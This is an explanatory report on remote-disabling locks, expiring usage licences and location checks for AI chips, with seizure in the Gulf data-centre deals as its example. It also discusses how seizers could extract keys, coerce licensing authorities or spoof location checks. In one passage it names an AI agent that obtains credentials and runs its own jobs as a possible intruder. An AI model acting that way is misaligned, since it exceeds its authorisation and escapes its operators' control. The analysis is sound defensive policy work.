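# Remote disabling and tamper-resistant AI chips as a defence against seizure

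## Why anyone would seize AI chips, and what a lock would take away

AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, and some of the largest data centres now under construction are in countries that neither design the chips nor will own most of them. Remote disabling is a proposed safeguard for chips in that position. A lock inside each chip would stop it from working unless a remote party, such as the maker or a regulator, kept renewing its permission to run. The chip would also erase the secrets stored on it if anyone prised it open. Much of the writing on such locks concerns export controls, but they might also protect chips against seizure, which means taking control of them without the owner's consent, by force, by law, by theft or through a network.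 The hope is that nobody would bother to take chips they could not use.

### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced deals to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis published by the American law and policy website Just Security, considered what each side could do if relations worsened. The US could withdraw or limit export licences. The Gulf states could stop paying or return to Chinese suppliers. If AI became so important that they felt they had to control it themselves, they could "even try to seize control of the chips".

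Press reports at the time put the Emirati quota at the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth of them would go to G42, the country's main AI company, and the rest to American firms running data centres on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Just Security, that campus could eventually hold 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, while the world's largest AI cluster at the time had 200,000. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of computing, starting with 18,000 chips.

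The first approvals were far smaller than the quota. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* cleared G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in force since July, eight American companies can bring advanced chips into the UAE without an export licence, and Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can buy them on the same terms. G42 and Core42, another Emirati computing company, have the same exemption until 6 April 2027, by which time they are supposed to have become American companies. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) points out that nobody has defined what that involves. Saudi Arabia still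 depends on a licence that Washington can revoke.

The public knows much less about security. In 2025 Just Security could not establish what physical and cyber protections the United States would attach to the chips, who would have remote access to the data centres, or what the penalties for a violation would be. Two months after the announcement, *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the security measures as "still being developed". The Commerce Department made its approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but published no details of them. The July 2026 rule relies on a list of approved users, existing restrictions on end use, and an American export control officer who works with the Emirati authorities. It does not mention a lock inside the chips or a check on their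 location, though the unpublished terms may include one. There is no publicly stated way for an owner or a government to switch off a captured cluster in Abu Dhabi.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, were fairly relaxed about the risk of a takeover. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, they wrote that nationalising data centres and pooling their chips "would not be straightforward", and that dividing the chips among several companies would reduce the risk. Just Security saw more danger in an arrangement where G42 owned the whole campus and American firms rented their portions of it. Events since then have mostly supported the Carnegie researchers' view. The UAE fought on the American side in the 2026 war with Iran, and after strikes on Gulf data centres, the authorities will probably spread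 most of the campus over several sites, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The aim is to protect the campus from missiles, but spreading out the chips also makes them harder to pool into one large training run.

But the man who controls G42 is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported that Emirati officials have indicated American investors will own most of the company. Even then, the buildings would remain under Emirati law and within reach of Emirati police.

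Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to cut off future export licences the US government's strongest tool against a takeover, because AI chips last only three to five years before they need replacing. But a government that seized a cluster of new chips could use them for several years before the embargo hurt. A treaty could also offer some legal protection. Estonia keeps copies of core state databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval, and some commentators have suggested similar "data embassies" for the Gulf. Such a treaty depends on the host government's willingness to honour it, and a lock in the chip is meant for cases where that willingness is missing.

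### Who might take them

A host government has a large advantage over anyone else who might seize AI chips, because it gets a working data centre. The power and cooling stay on, and many of the staff live in the country and must obey its courts. The government may not need soldiers to take control. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and that the laws of even close allies do not always fit American interests. A state can also threaten a takeover to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

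When the Emirati armed forces buy their own chips, as the July rule allows, there is no foreign owner to seize them from. A lock on those chips would restrict the customer, who would probably object.

An invading army starts with less than a host government, because the building it captures may be damaged and have no power, no link to the owner's network and no engineers. But it has time and the backing of a state, so it can ship the chips home and have a laboratory work on them for months.

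Thieves and smugglers take boards or servers, so weight matters to them. Brookings observes that an H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while a rival product, the Cerebras WSE-3, is much harder to steal. According to CNAS, smuggling has already given China illegal access to advanced chips. A smuggled chip may have a willing seller and a paying buyer, and "seizure" is then a loose word, because only the exporting government has not consented. The lock would still face much the same test, since the chip has ended up with someone the licensing rules exclude.

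An intruder on the network can use the chips without touching them. The intruder could be a foreign intelligence officer, a criminal, an employee with the right password, or an AI agent that has obtained credentials and runs its own jobs. The chips stay in the owner's racks, and their permissions keep renewing because the owner still appears to be using them. A lock designed for physical capture does nothing until the owner notices the intrusion, and by then the owner can cut the power anyway, because they still control the building.

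### What they would get

The most obvious reason to seize AI chips is to use their computing power, and its value depends on the number of chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that tens of thousands are enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. In their 2025 estimate, more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents would put a company on the way to frontier-scale data centres, and a million or more by 2027 could make the largest training cluster in the world. They rate Nvidia's GB200 at about 2.5 H100s. If the newer GB300 does at least as well, each of the 35,000-chip approvals comes to at least 87,500 H100-equivalents. That would be a serious military and scientific asset for whoever seized it, though well short of the frontier. A lock would directly take away this computing power by stopping the chips from running.

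The machines also hold other people's proprietary software, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other chips. Theft of software, data or weights is permanent, because nobody can recall a copy. EnterpriseAM quotes the consultant Jesse Marks as saying that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Stopping the processors does not wipe the disks beside them, and encryption protects stored weights only if the seizer cannot get the keys. A lock therefore protects the weights only if triggering it also destroys the keys.

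The resale value of spare parts is a smaller reason to seize a data centre, but almost no lock would remove it. A data centre full of disabled accelerators still contains memory, network switches, ordinary processors, transformers and cooling plant, all of which can be sold. This probably matters more to a thief than to a government.

An attacker may instead want to deprive the owner of the chips. A lock does not help against this, and may even serve the attacker's aim, since the owner cannot use a locked cluster for as long as the seizer holds it. Such an attacker could also destroy the chips with a missile, which a lock would do nothing to deter.

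### Denial and punishment

The distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial best shows where these locks fit. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, set it out most fully in his book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). A government deters by punishment when it threatens an attacker with harm unrelated to the thing attacked; Snyder's main example was nuclear retaliation. Denial, as he described it, works mainly by reducing the attacker's expected chance of success, for instance by keeping enough troops on the border.

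Roughly, an attack looks worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of capturing the target, *V* is its value once captured, and *C* is the expected cost of the attack. Guards and air defences lower *p*, and a threatened embargo raises *C*. A chip lock lowers *V* without making the chips harder to capture. This is a form of denial, the denial of value, which means making a thing useless to whoever takes it so that taking it is not worth the cost.

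Scorched earth belongs to the same category. A retreating army that burns its granaries makes the province worth less to the invader, though it can't keep the invader out and does no harm to the invader's own country. The defender loses the grain too, which is a reason to hesitate before burning it. Locking chips would sacrifice less, because an owner who recovered them could, in principle, unlock them.

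Suppose, using invented figures, that a cluster is worth 100 to a seizer who is certain of capturing it, with 70 for the computing, 20 for the stored models and 10 for the parts. A perfect lock on the processors would reduce that value to 30. If the seizer sees a one-in-five chance of breaking the lock, the computing has an expected value of 14 and the whole cluster is worth 44. The lock would then deter a seizer who expects costs of 50, but not one who expects costs of 40. It therefore deters only seizers whose expected costs are high enough, and that threshold depends on their own estimate of the chance of breaking the lock, not the designer's.

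Cutting off future chip sales, by contrast, is punishment, which has the usual weakness of also hurting whoever imposes it. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he doubts a change of control in Congress would reverse American policy, because of "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). A government in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could also conclude from this that an embargo would not last.

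### The parts of a lock

The standard proposal for putting locks into AI chips is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It relies on a few techniques that phones and servers already use.

Firmware is the software stored on a device that starts it and controls its hardware. An accelerator's firmware can include a lock, but a seizer who could install their own firmware would leave the lock out.

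A public-key signature lets a device tell the maker's firmware from anyone else's. The maker keeps a private key secret, but anyone may know the matching public key. In a toy version of one common method, the public key is the pair 3 and 33 and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the maker raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can cube 16, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, so the signature fits the message. A forger would need the private key, which is easy to work out when the public number is as small as 33. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from those with today's computers.

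If ordinary software carried out the check, whoever seized the chip could replace that software too. The check is therefore done by the root of trust, the part of a chip that checks everything else and that software cannot alter. It is typically a small program and a public key that the factory fixes permanently in the silicon. The program runs at power-on, verifies the signature on the firmware and halts if the check fails. CNAS gives the example of the iPhone, where similar on-chip mechanisms prevent unauthorised applications from being installed.

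Attestation lets an owner check remotely which software a chip is running. The chip uses its own secret key to sign a message that identifies itself and its software. An owner in California might receive a signed message from chip 4711 in Abu Dhabi stating that it runs firmware version 12, and compare that with the list of approved versions. Google already uses attestation to verify that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Attestation does not by itself prevent anyone from using a chip.

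The lock works through a usage licence, which CNAS calls an operating licence. This is a signed permission that the chip needs in order to work, much like the product key that unlocks paid software, and it is limited in time or in amount of computing. For example, a licence might allow chip 4711 to run until 30 November. The licensing authority is whoever holds the keys that sign these licences, and could be the manufacturer or a regulator. In CNAS's design, a hardened security module on the chip checks for a valid licence and up-to-date firmware, and blocks the chip if either is missing.

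All of this assumes that nobody opens the chip and reads out its secret key, or rewires the module that does the blocking. Tamper evidence leaves a mark when someone opens a device. Tamper response triggers a defence, such as a shop's card terminal erasing its keys when someone forces the casing. CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit now and then. That is sensible for export controls, where the holder of the chips wants to keep looking honest. It is worth very little after a seizure, because no inspector will get in and the owner already knows what happened. Against an army or a host government, the chip has to respond to the attack or withstand it.

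This is also where existing hardware is weakest. CNAS warned in January 2024 that commercial versions of these features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who physically possesses the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work to provide adequate protection.

The evidence on whether such a lock would survive a seizure is indirect, because none of it comes from a locked AI cluster that was seized. It includes designs, some on paper and some in prototype, and laboratory attacks in which researchers break the security features of real chips. These attacks give an idea of what an attack would cost, though under easier conditions than a war. The remaining evidence is by analogy with other things, such as oil wells and tractors, that people wrecked, disabled or locked to keep a captor from using them. The outcomes of those cases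 are known. The chance that anyone will try to seize AI chips is just as unsettled. In August 2026, Brookings left the likelihood and severity of the various threats to papers it had yet to publish.

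## Usage licences that expire

Some existing accelerators could perhaps run a basic usage licence without new hardware. The most detailed public plan for this is James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024). It builds on work by CNAS and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on what Petrie and RAND call offline licensing. Petrie was mainly concerned with smuggling and dangerous training runs, but he also expected that under his design stolen chips "would not function for long".

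### The 2024 design

The chip must already have three security features. It must check at start-up that its firmware carries the maker's signature. It must also have rollback protection, a counter that stores the number of the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. The counter can only go up, so nobody can remove the lock by reinstalling genuine firmware from before the lock existed. Third, the chip must have memory that keeps its contents without power and that outsiders cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists the signature check and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has the protected memory, because rollback protection depends on it, but he could not tell how much of that memory is free.

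A licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, the licence's serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last a little over six days. Counting cycles is useful after a seizure because it does not depend on the date, which a seizer could falsify.

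The lock would work like this:

1. The owner sends the chips' identity numbers to the licensing authority, by email if need be.
2. If the authority approves, it writes a licence for each chip and signs it with its private key.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip's memory. At start-up the chip compares the identity number with its own and checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. It also tests the signature against the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware.
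4. If everything fits, the chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until one arrives.

The record of used licences is a weak point. If it sat in ordinary flash memory, whoever seized the chip could copy the memory, use up a licence, then write the old copy back and use the licence again. Petrie would rather use tiny fuses in the chip, which nobody can restore once they have blown, but he thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If every licence blew one fuse, a chip with 100 of them would need licences of about 15 days each to last four years. Daily licences would take nearly 1,500 fuses. Restarts would use up fuses as well, because the chip loses any remaining allowance when the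 power goes off.

Petrie's fallback for chips without suitable memory is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a random number at start-up, and the owner sends it to the authority to be signed. With the toy key from earlier, if the chip's number on Monday is 4, the authority returns the signature 16 and the chip starts working. After a restart on Tuesday, the chip's number is 5. Monday's licence still gives 4, so the chip rejects it. The valid signature is now 14, because 14 cubed is 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33. A real nonce is so long that it will almost certainly never repeat.

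*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that repeats the lock thousands of times across the chip and uses the nonce as the main method. The nonce also protects better against seizure than numbered licences, which have no expiry date, so a batch lying unused in a captured server would still work months later. Petrie calls this stockpiling in the 2024 paper, and suggests that the authority ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before it issues more. A licence that answers a nonce can't be stockpiled, because it no longer works after the next restart.

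Losing the allowance at power-off would matter a great deal in a war. An army that unplugged the chips to ship them home would lose any time left on them, and a retreating owner could wipe out that time by cutting the power before leaving. But a host government that kept the building running would get all the remaining time.

Some versions of the idea limit an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance, which over four years adds up to about 15 days of work at full speed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unlicensed chips might keep a guaranteed minimum, such as running small clusters or approved models. This is meant to limit the authority's power over owners,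 but anyone who seized the chips would get the same minimum.

### Adoption

No chipmaker is publicly known to have adopted Petrie's design or any other licence that stops an accelerator on expiry. In 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that chips already in use could have the lock within a year. In August 2025 Nvidia stated in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. In an April 2026 survey of 20 ways of governing AI hardware, Ansari still classed off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as plausible but without a working prototype.

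The nearest commercial product seems to be Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock features of Intel's processors. RAND cited it as a sign that customers will put up with this kind of control. But it is weak evidence that they would accept a lock against seizure, because an Intel customer who doesn't pay for the extra features still has a working processor.

A firmware lock could still come fairly quickly if a chipmaker wanted one, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says only that licences on current chips "may be possible". A lock built into the silicon would take much longer. CNAS expected development to take 18 months to four years, and chips with the lock to need another four years to spread widely. If work began now, most accelerators would not have the lock until some time between 2032 and 2034.

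### Kill commands and dead-man designs

A kill command, a message telling a stolen chip to switch off, would be simpler than an expiring licence, but it works only if it arrives. A seizer can prevent that by unplugging a cable. Petrie points out that stolen chips may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and off the internet, so an "off" signal cannot reliably reach them.

Under a dead-man design, a chip stops working unless someone renews its licence. Someone who seizes the chip gains nothing by blocking messages to it, because that also blocks the next licence. Petrie and colleagues call an expiring licence "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because whoever has the device ultimately controls what information reaches it.

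The chips do not have to be online for this to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that someone could carry licences on a physical drive to an air-gapped data centre, which has no outside network connection. That would suit military customers and AI companies worried about theft of their models.

A dead-man design does nothing until the current licence runs out, whereas a kill command that gets through works at once. It also depends on the authority knowing that it should stop signing. The authority will hear about it if troops storm a data centre, but it may keep issuing licences for months if a court quietly orders local staff to run the government's jobs and keep sending the usual requests.

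An owner could use both a kill command for chips that are still connected and an expiry date for the rest. But a kill command gives hackers another way to shut down chips that nobody has stolen. Petrie and colleagues have this worry about tamper response, which can permanently destroy a chip in their design. They keep it separate from everything else on the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

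### How long a licence should last

An attacker who seizes chips at a random moment can use them for half the licence period on average. That is 15 days for a 30-day licence, or about 1% of a chip's four-year life, and 12 hours for a one-day licence, or about 0.03%. An attacker who strikes just after renewal gets twice as long.

The table compares these figures with the outages that short licences would cause, assuming that the owner renews each licence only when it runs out and that the link to the authority fails at a random moment.

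| Licence length | Average time left to a seizer | Share of a four-year life | Share just after renewal | Chance that a 12-hour outage stops a chip | Chance that a three-day outage stops a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.03% | 0.07% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.24% | 0.48% | 7% | 43% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 3.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 3% |

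The authority could renew different chips on different days, so that a seizer would gain nothing by attacking just after a renewal. With 30-day licences, seized chips would then run for an average of 15 days whenever the attack came. The cluster would shrink steadily, and half the chips would have stopped working after 15 days, which would inconvenience anyone who needed the whole cluster for one large training run.

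Even so, 1% of a big cluster's life can be a lot of computing. The US government approved a purchase by G42 of at least 87,500 H100-equivalents, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the seizer managed 40% of that rate, 15 days would yield about 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Fifteen days would therefore be enough to train a model well above that threshold, while twelve hours would yield about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, well below it. The seizer would need code, data and engineers ready on the first day. A host government could plan for that, but an army that had just captured the building probably could not.

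A month-long licence is short enough to make the chips a bad long-term investment for a thief. But it may not stop a government that wants to do one urgent job, which is an argument for licences of a day or less.

The argument against expiring licences is that a chip stops after the same time whether its link has failed or someone has stolen it, because it gets no new licence in either case. An owner who wants chips to keep running through a week without contact must also give a seizer a week of use. Renewing early does not solve this. Renewing a seven-day licence every day would protect the owner from any outage shorter than six days, but it would also leave a seizer with six to seven days of use, instead of an average of three and a half if the licence were renewed only at expiry.

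Suppose the link fails for three days once a year. Over four years, a cluster on one-day licences would lose about ten days of work, and a cluster on 30-day licences about 14 hours. An owner who chose the shorter licence would give up more than nine days of use to shorten a seizer's use by 14.5 days, in a seizure that will probably never happen. The shorter licence makes sense only if the owner thinks a seizure is quite likely, or that even two weeks of use by the wrong people would be a disaster.

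Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore contact by satellite link or by carrying storage devices to the site. His calculations, however, assume two licences a day for each lock, which would leave much less time. Licence requests also send out about 10 kilobytes of data, and he concedes that operators of air-gapped data centres may fear that this will leak secrets.

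An authority could also change the interval as the danger changes. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips stop working unless they install a firmware update about every three months, on a schedule the authority can tighten or loosen. Using short licences only in a crisis would avoid most of their drawbacks, but that is also when cables and power lines are most likely to fail. With the nonce method, every chip needs a new licence after a power cut, so a data centre hit by a missile could have its electricity back and still be unable to compute until it reached the authority.

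### Who holds the keys

Anyone who obtains the authority's private key can sign licences forever, which makes the lock useless. Petrie would keep the keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who stole one key could not unlock every chip.

The theft of the authority's private key is hard to remedy once the chips have been seized. In the 2024 design, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so the maker could issue an update with a new key, but the seizer would not install it. In the 2025 design, the public key is wired into the silicon and cannot be changed.

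The maker's firmware-signing key also needs protection. Petrie warns that someone who stole it could make modified firmware look legitimate. Such firmware could leave out the lock, as could firmware from an employee who had been bribed or threatened. A firmware lock can therefore be defeated through the maker's signing process even if the regulator keeps the licence key safe.

An attacker could also coerce the authority into issuing licences without stealing its key. A host government could arrest the authority's local staff, or hold the owner's employees until the licences resumed. Keeping the keys, and everyone who can use them, outside the host country would help, but it would not protect against a hostage-taker who bargains with the authority's own government. Petrie thinks a regulator, not the chipmaker, should decide who gets a licence, because a company may be reluctant to refuse a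 customer. A regulator might resist commercial pressure better but would be more exposed to diplomatic pressure.

Several parties could share control so that none can sign a licence alone. Petrie mentions a rule under which two-thirds of the regulators must sign. Petrie and colleagues discuss licences that need approval from any one of a group of governments, a majority, or all of them. Suppose three parties share control, and a seizer has a 10% chance of coercing each one, while each has a 5% chance of being out of reach when the owner needs a licence. If any one signature is enough, the seizer gets a licence 27% of the time, but the owner almost never goes without. If all three must sign, the seizer succeeds only 0.1% of the time, but the owner fails to get a licence 14% of the time. If two must sign, the seizer succeeds 2.8% of the time and the owner fails 0.7% of the time, which looks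 like the best compromise.

These invented figures assume that the three holders' problems are independent, but a war could affect all three at once. Ansari found no prototype of such shared control over AI training, and lists how to handle an unresponsive party as an open question.

An authority that expected to give way under pressure could destroy its keys. Nobody could then sign a licence, so threatening the staff would achieve nothing. Destroying the keys is much closer to scorched earth than letting a licence lapse, because the owner might recover the building and find the chips permanently useless. Petrie (2025) considers the loss of all keys only as an attack that an enemy might use to disable the owner's chips everywhere, and recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Those backups would make deliberate destruction harder to carry out and much harder to prove,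 and a seizer who suspected that one copy survived would keep up the pressure.

Whether the step is irreversible depends on the design. With a firmware lock, the chipmaker could revive the chips by issuing new firmware with a new public key, so the seizer would turn to the chipmaker. A key wired into the silicon cannot be replaced, so the chips would stay disabled. The authority would also need separate keys for each site, or it would disable the owner's chips in Texas along with those in Abu Dhabi.

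### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In Nvidia's post, David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, argued that building a kill switch into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because it creates a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and someone who got control of the switch could turn them off. Reber cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted this encryption chip from 1993, and the government would have had access to its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*, the government abandoned it.

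Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the post followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in Nvidia's chips. Petrie had hoped that chipmakers would welcome licensing because it might let them sell to customers whom export controls exclude, but in China the suspicion that chips could be locked had become a problem for sales.

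Still, Reber is right that a licensing authority would be a single point of failure. It would be an attractive target, and someone who disabled it for longer than the licences last would stop every chip that depends on it. Splitting the keys and keeping backups would reduce this danger but not remove it. Limiting the licences to large clusters of accelerators would help more, since a lock against seizure is not worth having on other devices, such as medical scanners.

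The Clipper comparison is weaker because Clipper's keys gave access to private messages, while a licence key only gives a chip permission to run. A thief who stole a licence key would not learn what anybody was computing. Flaws in the lock could still stop legitimate work, as Petrie acknowledges. Customers did not trust the government with Clipper's keys, and licences would again require them to trust a government with keys to their equipment.

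Advocates of chip locks often compare them to the feature that lets owners remotely disable a lost phone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the example of an iPhone in proposing that AI chips should need regular authorisation from the "compute provider". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. In Nvidia's post, which came out after the paper, Reber rejected the phone comparison because a phone's owner chooses to use the feature and controls it, while a hardwired kill switch is permanent and controlled by someone else. He compared the kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

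That is a good objection to locks that enforce export controls, where a government holds the key and the owner may be the target. It is weaker against a lock meant to prevent seizure, because the owner could hold the key. An American cloud company that put such a lock on its own chips in Abu Dhabi and kept the keys in the United States would be in much the same position as the phone's owner. The lock would not protect G42's own chips, because a government that could take the chips from G42 could also take the keys.

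Hendrycks and colleagues also admit that their measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security". They want to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, so a lock that stops half of them is half a success. An imperfect lock is less useful against seizure, because someone who holds 35,000 identical chips in one building can spend months looking for a method of attack, and may be able to use it on all of them.

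Some people who have worked on the idea also have doubts. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, co-wrote RAND's report on offline licensing and gave Petrie comments on the 2024 design. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote with Girish Sastry and others, calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", as quoted by Ansari. This is a judgement about readiness, supported by the lack of a prototype two years later, and it doesn't show that the lock can't work.

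Ansari thinks the main obstacle is political, because many states will not accept chips that a foreign power can switch off. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor", the United States. For the Gulf this is probably the hardest objection to answer. The host government is the party most likely to seize the chips, and it can bar locked chips from the country or go back to Chinese suppliers. It would have to accept the lock in advance, perhaps as a condition of getting the chips.

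Some advocates of chip security in Washington have stopped asking for an off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, said in reply to Nvidia that it did not want kill switches either. It supports the Chip Security Act, a bill about locating chips, and claims that the bill forbids kill switches. But the sentence it quotes states only that the bill must not be read as requiring them, so a chipmaker could still add a usage licence voluntarily.

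## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is less ambitious than a usage licence. It would require American AI chips sold abroad to have a safeguard that shows whether anyone has moved them to a country such as China, but it would not provide a way to disable them. In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law, much closer than any proposal for an off-switch has come. One safeguard it allows is location verification, which checks where a chip is, usually by timing a signal sent to the chip and back.

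### Timing a reply

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a message reaches a chip and the answer comes back within one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 km in total, so the chip is at most 100 km away. Suppose an exporter has told the US government that a chip is in Singapore. A check could work like this:

1. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
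2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks it against that chip's public key.
4. The server multiplies the number of milliseconds by 100 to get the greatest possible distance in kilometres.

A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 km of the server. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the chip may not be in Singapore. But it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

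A smuggler who had moved the chip to Shenzhen could not pass the timing check by using a relay in Singapore, because the messages would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. The smuggler also could not prepare the answer in advance without knowing the nonce. Delaying the reply would be easy but would only enlarge the circle. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a very large circle, or one that reaches into a hostile country, would look suspicious. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, at up to about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. Even then, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

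A copied key defeats the check, because the server identifies a chip only by its signature. Someone who read the secret key out of a chip in Shenzhen could put it on a cheap computer in Singapore. That computer would sign every nonce and reply within 4 milliseconds, while the real chip stayed offline. Researchers have already extracted comparable keys from some server processors. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip in the shipment, which could be a lot of work.

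Real measurements are less precise than the theory suggests. Cables seldom run in straight lines, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said he expected a general, country-level location. He said this would still be far more than what is known now by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

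Country-level accuracy is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen. It would be harder to confirm that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, because the city is less than 200 km from the Chinese border and the reply would have to arrive in well under 2 milliseconds.

But the method is cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, found that chipmakers could probably implement it in the near future using only software on the chips. Setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million, about the price of a few dozen high-end AI chips.

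### How many chips smugglers move

The case for location checks depends mainly on smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. A more recent estimate puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares that total to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

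Investigators have documented far less than that. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS also traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia processors along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, that would be roughly 450 chips, a thousandth of the larger estimate.

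The same investigation linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether Megaspeed diverted hardware to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. If a large share of those purchases went to China, the high estimates would look quite plausible.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that court cases and journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. These set a minimum for the total, which researchers estimate with statistical models. Researchers have to assume what share of smuggling goes undetected, and Feldgoise noted that it makes a big difference whether that share is 50% or 90%. If investigators knew of 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

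Even by the low figures, buyers in China pay billions of dollars for chips that come without the maker's consent or support, presumably because the chips work. Today's accelerators therefore seem to keep most of their value for unauthorised users, who would include anyone who seized them.

### The CSET study

Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most thorough public comparison of ways to locate AI chips in October 2026. They considered five kinds of method:

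- physical inspections, in which someone visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, guesses based on the networks a chip connects to, and the timed replies described above, which CSET calls ping-based location verification

CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security at first let companies use any method that meets all four.

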